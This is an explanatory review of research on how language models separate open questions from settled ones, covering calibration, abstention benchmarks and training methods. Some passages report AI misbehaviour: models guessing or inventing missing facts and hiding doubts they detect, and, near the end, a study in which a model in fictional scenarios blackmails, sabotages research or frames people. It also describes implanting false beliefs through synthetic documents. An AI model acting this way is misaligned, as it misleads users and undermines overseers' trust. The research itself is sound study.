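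When a model is asked whether it is conscious, "it's uncertain" describes the open question better than a flat "no", but a model trained to say it may not have weighed any evidence. The tester would have to ask for reasons to find out whether the model is arguing from a lack of proof. It could do this to deny consciousness ("nobody has shown that I'm conscious, so I'm not") or to claim it ("nobody has shown that I'm not, so I am"). The studies of self-reports count denials and admissions, not arguments from a lack of proof.

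The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is a poor guide to whether philosophers think today's language models are conscious. In it, 3.4% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems were conscious, and 82.4% rejected it. Asked about future systems, 39.2% said yes and 26.8% said no. A model that cites the 82.4% as philosophers' view of itself misapplies the result, because respondents were judging the systems of 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

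### Believed, known and true

To use expert opinion properly, a model has to separate "most philosophers believe this" from "this is true". The closest benchmark for this is KaBLE, which a Stanford team led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun released in 2024. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The team's 2025 paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, reports results for 24 models.

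One task checks whether a model will acknowledge a user's false belief. In an example from Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), a user says they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The correct answer is 10%, but the model tends to explain that this is a myth. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% for true beliefs and 64.4% for false ones, while DeepSeek R1's was over 90% and 14.4%.

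Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares average results for models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 with those for models released from then on. The newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the older models' 38.6%. For beliefs attributed to someone else, such as "Mary believes that...", the drop was only 1.6% for the newer models and 15.5% for the older ones. The newer models could therefore separate belief from fact when the believer was a third person. Their difficulty acknowledging users' false beliefs may come largely from a tendency to correct users.

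KaBLE doesn't test either form of the argument from ignorance, and its factual statements are known to be true or false, so it can't show how models handle open questions. The models it tested are obsolete, and no published KaBLE results appear to cover the leading models of 2026. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results from a different test of reasoning about beliefs, using a measure that requires correct answers to every variant of a question. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4, the best-scoring model in 2023, and 87.5 for people.

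### Two opposite faults

A model can err by presenting a contested view as established or by treating every philosophical question as equally open. The second approach has some support among philosophers. A comment on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, quotes the claim that credible disagreement has persisted for millennia on every significant philosophical subject. Even if that is true, the sides may not be equally strong or equally popular.

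The first fault is probably worse for someone who asks a model only one question, because they may never learn that there is another side. The second is harder to catch, because "Philosophers disagree about this" is true of every question in the survey, and a model can repeat it each time without saying anything false. But a user who always gets that answer can't tell that philosophers are much more divided about time travel than about the external world.

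No published study appears to measure both faults on the same questions. A tester could do so by asking models to estimate what share of philosophers held each view in 2020. A model that divided opinion equally among realism, idealism and scepticism would put realism at 33%, about 46 points too low. One that reported a consensus on time travel would be wrong by a similar amount. If the user then added that nobody has disproved one of the views, the estimates should stay the same, because that claim doesn't change the survey's results.

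## What calibration and abstention scores measure

A tester can check a model's estimate of expert opinion against a survey, but to check the model's confidence that a claim is true, the tester has to know whether it is true. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

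Suppose a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions. It states 90% confidence in ten answers, and nine of those are right. It states 50% confidence in the other ten, and five are right. This model is perfectly calibrated. A second model that gives the same 20 answers with 70% confidence in each is also perfectly calibrated, because 14 of the 20 are right. But the first model is more useful, since we can tell from its confidence which answers to rely on.

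The Brier score measures this difference. For each answer, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 on its confident answers and 0.25 on the others, or 0.17 overall. The second scores

(14 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7²) / 20 = 0.21.

A third model that stated 100% confidence in all 20 answers would score 0.30 and would not be calibrated.

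### Facts a model lacks and answers nobody has

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai (not Gil Kalai, who ran Polymath3), and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model lacked a fact that Adam Kalai knew, whereas in early November 2026, as far as the public knew, nobody had resolved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

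A model that doesn't know the birthday should say so and suggest looking it up, because it would be false to say that nobody knows. Nobody does know whether the conjecture is true, so the model should say that rather than suggest looking up the answer. A model could be excellent at recognising gaps in its own knowledge and still be poor at recognising what nobody knows.

Most calibration tests cover only the first case, because a probability can't be scored without an outcome. A tester could wait for open questions to be answered. A model that gave both the Hirsch conjecture and local smoothing a probability of 0.7 in September would now have a Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a model that gave both 0.5. But two questions are too few to show much about a model, and even a larger set might be unrepresentative, because the questions people answer may be easier than the ones that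 stay open. Some philosophical questions may never be answered.

### Why a probability can't express "open"

A probability of 0.5 can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there is none. One way to separate these cases, besides belief functions and imprecise probabilities, is to represent a belief with a probability distribution instead of a single number. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) do this in *AUTODISCOVERY* for a system that chooses its own scientific hypotheses to test. They ask a model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, count the *k* answers of "true", and represent its belief by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*. Before any answers, this distribution is flat between 0 and 1. After 15 answers of "true" out of 30, it peaks at 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation falls from about 0.29 to 0.09.

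The curve's width mostly measures how precisely the tester knows how the model tends to answer. Asking 300 times instead of 30 would narrow the curve, reducing the standard deviation to about 0.03, without giving the model any more evidence about the hypothesis.

Even a perfect measure of the amount of evidence would not show whether a question is settled. In 2025 a computer scientist could reasonably have given the Exponential Time Hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and still have called it open. So a tester who wants to know whether a model distinguishes open questions from settled ones has to ask it directly which are which.

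One way is to ask for three probabilities, that the claim is settled as true, that it is open, and that it is settled as false, at a stated date. The Brier score extends to this case by adding up the squared errors for the three options. If the question is open, a forecast of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14,

while a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. The table gives the scores for each possible status.

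| Forecast (settled true, open, settled false) | If settled true | If open | If settled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.06 | 1.46 |

Applied to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the second forecast would have scored 0.06 at the start of November and 1.46 in December.

Exaggeration doesn't pay under this score. If a model's actual probabilities are *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ and it reports *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, its expected score by its own lights is

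Σ(*r*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² + Σ*b*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ).

The report affects only the first sum, which is smallest when the report equals the actual probabilities.

When a claim is settled as true, the score gives the same 2-point penalty for complete confidence that the claim is open as for complete confidence that it is settled as false. This is a defect, because most people would consider the second mistake worse. Scoring also requires someone to decide each question's status, which is easy for a theorem and often hard for a medical finding.

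### Tests of when to abstain

An abstention test checks only whether a model withholds an answer when it should, without requiring it to give a probability. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lack necessary information, for example when a user gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, are unclear, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training.

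The most relevant group here is "answer unknown", which contains questions without a documented and generally accepted answer. It was the only group the leading models handled well, and they were nearly perfect on one of its datasets, Known Unknowns. But they almost never abstained on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the patient's details.

So these models usually identified questions that had no known answer. But the group mixes unsolved problems with predictions about the future and requests that a text-based assistant can't fulfil. Recognising that next year's lottery numbers are unknown doesn't require weighing evidence, and a model may have memorised that a famous problem is unsolved. None of the questions includes information that might lead a model to treat the matter as settled, such as the fact that every attempted refutation has failed.

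Kirichenko and colleagues put disputed moral questions in a different group, "subjective", where the models did worse. They define that group as questions whose correct answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience. A moral realist would say that disputed moral questions have answers we haven't agreed on, so calling them subjective means taking a side in an open dispute.

Kirichenko and colleagues' most surprising result came from comparing two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The table shows each model's accuracy on answerable questions and how often it abstained on unanswerable ones, averaged over the datasets.

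| Model | Accuracy (%) | Abstained when it should (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B, made from it | 80 | 43 |

Abstention fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, giving the average drop of 24 that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Sometimes it invented the missing information. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on maths problems but did not improve its abstention, and worsened it on one dataset.

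Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training models with rewards for correct final answers pushes them to give definite answers. Their direct evidence for this is modest. In a series of models whose training stages were all public, adding such rewards lowered abstention from 67% to 66% in the larger model and from 53% to 51% in the smaller. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%. These averages cover all six groups, so they don't show how much reasoning training affects answers about unsolved problems.

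The grading also calls for some caution. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time. Its prompt included the answer key's label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which could have swayed it in borderline cases. Direct answers with a caveat counted as abstentions, which suits open questions because "probably true, but nobody has proved it" is a good answer to many of them.

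All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reports that reasoning models detect internally whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't state it. If newer models share this fault, part of the problem is that their answers omit what the models can detect, as in Zyskind's comparison of models' judgments with their ordinary answers.

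### AA-Omniscience and known facts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has more recent scores for how models handle gaps in their own knowledge. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, which a model can answer or decline. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

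Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly than Astra.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69% (22 of the 32% it didn't get right). Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest.

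A low rate doesn't mean a model knows much either, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it can't answer. In September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

Changes to the test questions can also make rates hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so the later rate of 59% does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

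None of these figures measures how models treat open questions. Artificial Analysis drew the test's original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources and made them unambiguous, so every question has a known answer. Whether a model guesses or declines therefore shows only how it responds when it lacks an established fact. Astra might guess about an obscure court case and still correctly call a conjecture open, while Argon might decline to answer about the case and still accept the conjecture because nobody has refuted it.

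### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this bluffing on how the field grades its models. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets six right. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the model that guesses scores 76 and the other scores 70. Developers who select or train models for higher scores will end up with one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading, and only one could give any credit for "I don't know".

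They propose to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

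This is above zero when *c*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *c*)*t*. The term −*ct* appears on both sides, so the condition reduces to *c* > *t*. Answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with *t* = 0.9 it costs 9. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

AA-Omniscience's net score is the case *t* = 0.5, since Artificial Analysis (2025) adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon under ordinary grading (68 to 59) but lower under the net score (46 to 54). If each wrong answer lost 9 points, the same responses would give Carbon about 18 and Fable −130. Models told of the higher penalty would presumably decline to answer more often, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated.

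The proposal has limits, some of which the paper discusses. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" treats small and large errors alike and ignores many ways of expressing doubt, such as hedging or leaving out a detail. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The rule helps only a model whose confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

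A more basic problem with open questions is that a confidence threshold can encourage flat statements of unproved claims. Someone who was 95% confident in the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2025 would have followed the instructions by answering "true" at a threshold of 0.9. To avoid this, the test has to ask "Has anyone proved or refuted it?" rather than "Is it true?" Then "open" is a correct answer, not an abstention, and earns the full point even under ordinary grading. Ordinary grading does harm here mainly when a test leaves "open" off the list of answers, or includes so few open questions that never choosing it has almost no effect on a model's score.

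Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. This lets them estimate error rates for arbitrary facts. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

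This proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. The paper discusses false statements in the text only informally, so it gives no estimate for conjectures that many pages present as fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" exactly when it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. This closed-world assumption would count a true statement missing from Wikipedia as an error, and a conjecture that Wikipedia wrongly called proved as a fact.

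### Whether confidence follows the evidence

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are correct. An argument from ignorance is a fault in how confidence responds to evidence or its absence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) came closer to measuring this fault by varying the evidence and recording how confidence changed. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions on science, trivia and arithmetic, with a supporting passage altered in several ways, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows GPT-4o's averages for 200 science questions.

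| Evidence supplied | Stated confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 |
| Full passage | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| About half of its sentences | 94.8 | 82.0 |
| Full passage plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7 | 90.5 |
| Only sentences that conflict with it | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| A passage about another question | 86.1 | 70.0 |

GPT-4o was overconfident in every row, but its confidence rose with good evidence and fell with conflicting evidence, as it should. Half a passage raised both confidence and accuracy, so treating incomplete evidence as a useful hint was reasonable. An unrelated passage lowered the model's confidence by about six points, though it should have made no difference. Adding contradictions to the full passage made little difference, perhaps because the model could identify the correct sentences.

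In a second task, every passage contained the right answer, but some came from better sources, such as a respected authority instead of an anonymous post, or an experiment instead of an eyewitness. The models stated more confidence when the evidence was stronger, but with authoritative sources and with detailed passages, their accuracy was sometimes lower than with the weaker versions.

That mismatch is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Even the anonymous posts were correct, so a model that sensibly trusted them less would get a worse calibration score on this test. The study also averages a model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. Bayes' theorem describes how confidence in a single claim should change, but a rise in the average from 92.5% to 98.6% doesn't necessarily mean the model became surer of any one claim.

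The models are old, and every question had a known answer. Kim and colleagues never gave a model a report of a failed search. Their method would work well for that test, using the strong and weak drug trials from the earlier example as evidence.

### How a calibrated model can still argue from ignorance

Suppose that the 20 questions in the first example ask whether 20 drugs are safe, and that nobody has found harm from any of them. Ten have been thoroughly tested, and nine of those are safe. The other ten have hardly been tested, and five of those are safe. A model that gives each drug a 70% chance of being safe, because nobody has shown otherwise, is perfectly calibrated, since 14 of the 20 are safe. But 70% is 20 points too high for the barely tested drugs, because the model ignores how little they have been tested.

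This model has a Brier score of 0.21, while a model that took account of the testing would score 0.17. A model that knew less about drugs could also score 0.21, so finding the cause requires checking calibration separately for the two groups. Among the barely tested drugs, the model is 70% confident but right only half the time. If its confidence matched its accuracy within each group, that would be good evidence that it doesn't give too much weight to the absence of a refutation, at least for claims like these.

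Poor calibration is weak evidence that a model argues from ignorance. A model can be overconfident about someone's birthday without inferring anything from the fact that nobody has disproved it. Training methods that reward calibrated confidence therefore wouldn't necessarily stop a model from arguing from ignorance. The training questions would also have to vary in how thoroughly people had searched for a refutation, and the model would have to be told how thorough each search was.

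## Training models to keep open and settled apart

A model learns by predicting text, imitating sample answers and earning rewards, and each of these could make it better or worse at distinguishing open claims from settled ones. Most of the relevant experiments use claims already known to be true or false. They show how well training can teach a model to apply labels such as "false" or "I don't know", but teaching it to apply the label "open" may work differently.

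### Documents that announce they are false

Text about an open question often carries a warning, such as a note that a result is preliminary, but a model could learn the result without the warning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a much blunter warning. They chose 24 false claims and had language models write news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated each claim as true. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

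The trained models usually acted as if the claim were true. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes are baked at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature in related tasks. Warning the model in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false, and instructing it to use common sense, made only a slight difference.

Slocum and colleagues then added a line to the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the documents also listed which of their contents were false. Both warnings weakened belief in blatantly false claims, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The models easily identified the warning when asked about it.

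The training method may explain the results. The warning is one short passage above hundreds of words that assert the claim. Those words are easier to predict if the model treats the claim as true, and the training doesn't penalise it for later repeating the claim without the warning. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Open conjectures are usually plausible, and warnings failed to stop models from learning plausible claims. But those warnings described the claims as "false" rather than "unproven", and the rest of each document contradicted the warning. A review article that uses "may" and "if" throughout trains the model to predict hedged wording, so it might teach the doubt along with the claim.

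Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that worked. They trained the model on conversations whose instructions called the facts false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer acted on the false facts. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations gave only partial protection.

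People can also forget a warning but remember the claim. *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* reports two experiments in which repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false helped at first, but made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. The claim had become familiar while the memory of its context had faded, though models may fail for a different reason.

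### Labels that training makes informative

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a more encouraging result from a smaller, older experiment. Researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions that matched aliases to famous people, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag agreed with the answers, and definitions with a second tag contradicted them. The model then treated new definitions as if the first tag meant "the following is true" and the second meant "the following is false".

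In that experiment, the model could learn what the tags meant from the questions and answers. Slocum and colleagues' documents had warnings but no questions whose right answers depended on heeding the warnings. A model may need practice questions before it learns from a label such as "open", although the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

Training may also need many different claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to treat anything inside a "facts" tag as true. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false claims, each with its claim in the tag. They included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then tested it with simple questions about false claims it hadn't seen. Before training, 9% of responses acted on the claim without mentioning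 the tag. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. All these claims came from the same generator, and the rate was lower on claims from two public datasets.

Training on invented claims can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained in the usual way, on documents about a single false claim, got worse at this, while the model trained with the tag kept most of the ability. So a developer who trains a model on invented open questions should check that it can still recognise real facts.

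### Corrections and the wording of doubt

Training on corrections may work better than adding warnings. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose fine-tuning models on text that includes 5% to 10% false claims paired with corrections. Across four families of models, this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 12 percentage points and rejection of misinformation by 30 points.

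This kind of test can't distinguish a model that rejects false claims from one that rejects all unproved claims. A model trained only on falsehoods and corrections has no examples of claims it should leave open. Raza and colleagues also list hedging among the patterns that make falsehoods persuasive. A model that learned to treat hedging as a sign of falsehood would be badly prepared for open questions, since describing them honestly requires hedging.

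Correcting what a model says about a claim may not correct everything it does with the claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and tested them with direct questions and with a game in which the best choice depended on the facts. After training on 1,000 false documents, the models gave the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time, but they made the corresponding choice in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true documents. Later training on the truth restored the correct answers but not the decisions. A model could likewise learn to call a claim "open" when asked and still act as if it were settled.

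Tian and Rizoiu also studied Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Posts with misleading wording about arrests led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson, even when the posts still gave the number as 24. A developer who corrects the figures in a training text but not its wording may therefore leave the false impression in place.

Training can also reduce the range of doubt a model expresses. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) counted hedges in 276,778 chest X-ray reports and in reports by models trained to write them. The most common hedge was "likely" in the original reports and "appears" in the models' reports. "Likely" gives some idea of a probability, while "appears" may only describe the image. The models still hedged, but with a narrower vocabulary, which could make it harder to tell a probable diagnosis from a doubtful one.

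### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model directly on the answer "I don't know". *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple way to do this and tested it on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The model first answers a set of questions, and "I don't know" then replaces the training answer for each question it got wrong. The trained models were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer than models that answered everything. Some of that improvement would come from declining hard questions, even if the model knew no more than before.

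Models trained to say "I don't know" also start to decline questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of this to similar questions with conflicting training answers. Suppose a model knows one minor composer's birth date but not another's. Questions about the two dates may produce almost identical internal activity in the model, but the training answer is a date for the first and "I don't know" for the second. Learning to decline the second question makes the model more likely to decline the first as well.

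Luck can create the same conflict, because R-Tuning tests the model on each question only once. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, there is a 50% chance that the two questions get different kinds of training answer, even though the model is equally reliable on both. Several attempts per question would give a better estimate of how reliably the model answers it.

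*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends this training to models that search for documents before they answer. It trains the model to either give the correct answer or refuse, depending on what the model knows and what the documents supply. This is closer to what open questions require, since a model can learn to respond differently to the same question when the evidence differs.

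None of these methods teaches a model to recognize questions that nobody can answer yet. They compare the model's answers with an answer key to find the questions it gets wrong, so their questions must have known answers. A developer could add open questions and mark them "open" in the answer key. But under R-Tuning's rule, a model that wrongly answered "true" to an open question would be trained to say "I don't know", so the training data needs "nobody knows" as a separate answer.

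### Rewarding honest confidence

When developers train models with rewards, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which favours guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence *q* with each answer, and changed the reward to

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer.

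Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected reward is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

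A model can't gain under this reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that earns exactly 0, which is never more than the *p*² expected from an honest answer. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors without limit, can reward deliberate mistakes. With that score, a model that honestly stated a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would earn 0.

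Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also tested the model on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, maths, science and common sense. The table gives accuracy, then the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

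| Training | Questions like those in training | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the usual reward made calibration worse than before training, while the new one nearly halved the original error. The remaining error of 21 percentage points is still too large for a user to rely on the model's stated confidence. A separate classifier that judged another model's answers did almost as well, with errors of 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on unfamiliar ones, but it requires running a second large model.

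A model could also get a low calibration error by stating the same moderate confidence every time, so Damani and colleagues checked whether right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones. On the unfamiliar questions, a model trained with the new reward gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one about 68% of the time. After ordinary training, the rate was 50%, as expected by chance.

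When the researchers trained on maths problems instead, they also tested a version of the model that they had first fine-tuned on a few hundred written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell sharply. Training a small model too narrowly on examples of doubt, even good ones, can apparently displace its other skills.

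Later work builds on this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) aims to express confidence in words, and includes a prompt for polishing an answer while preserving the confidence that each sentence conveys. Such wording could still hide whether a question is open or settled, because "very probably true" fits both a well-supported conjecture and a half-remembered fact.

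The missing paragraphs make Damani and colleagues' experiment a useful template for training on incomplete evidence. But every question had a known answer, so the model could learn to lower its confidence without learning to say that the evidence is inconclusive. For an open claim, *c* is unknown, so a developer would have to use the three-way score to reward judgments of the claim's status instead.

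### Whether preference training favours confident wording

In preference training, people compare two answers, and a separate model learns to predict which one they would choose. Developers then reward the main model for answers that this preference model scores highly, but the preference model may have learned people's preference for firm answers.

Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. These results fit the concern that training on human preferences leads models to overstate claims, but overconfidence can also come from rewarding correct answers, as it did in their own experiment, which used no human preferences. A better test would give a preference model pairs of answers that differ only in whether they call a claim "true" or "open". If the preference model scored "true" higher for open claims, training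 with it would push the main model to overstate them.

A preference model can be a poor guide outside the cases its developers had in mind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used one to select training examples of good behaviour in ethical dilemmas, which worked worse than having a language model check whether the behaviour was acceptable. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations. It could be similarly unreliable for unproved claims.

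### From rules to reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI also train models on written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the model's values, character and ethics in 20,000 words. Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which includes the revised guidance on consciousness mentioned earlier, a principle about one open question. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) connects some of the differences between the documents to a disagreement about whether clear rules or good judgment works better.

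For open questions, a rule might be "Don't call a claim true because nobody has refuted it." A model that knew only this rule might also refuse to conclude that Smith is coming to the staff picnic, even when everyone has replied and Smith hasn't declined. If the model also knew the reason for the rule, that a missing refutation means little unless someone would have refuted the claim if it were false, it could tell the picnic case apart from an open question.

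Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training examples work better when they include reasons, though in a different area. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well in similar situations lowered the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

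To produce the examples with reasons, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction, then removed it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action, but also to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. We therefore can't tell how much the part about uncertainty contributed. That part also concerned uncertainty about what to do, not about whether a claim is true.

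The training examples didn't have to resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model to advise users facing their own ethical dilemmas. This training improved test results as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, so much of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers, not just the choice of topic.

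Li and colleagues studied how explanations of a preference affect what a model learns from identical examples of it. They trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

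Training on an example of a model calling a conjecture "open" could teach the model to check for evidence, to be cautious about everything, or merely to attach the word "open" to mathematics. Documents that explain why the conjecture is called open might help the model learn the intended lesson.

Explaining rules may also help prevent models from misusing them. In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Adding explanations reduced this misuse from 20% to 2% in one model and from 6% to zero in another, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12% and 2%. Both changes improved the models' overall behavior, so the results don't support relying on explanations alone.

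### How far the training carries over

The evidence on whether such training carries over to new situations is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. But training directly on test-like situations improved test scores much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere.

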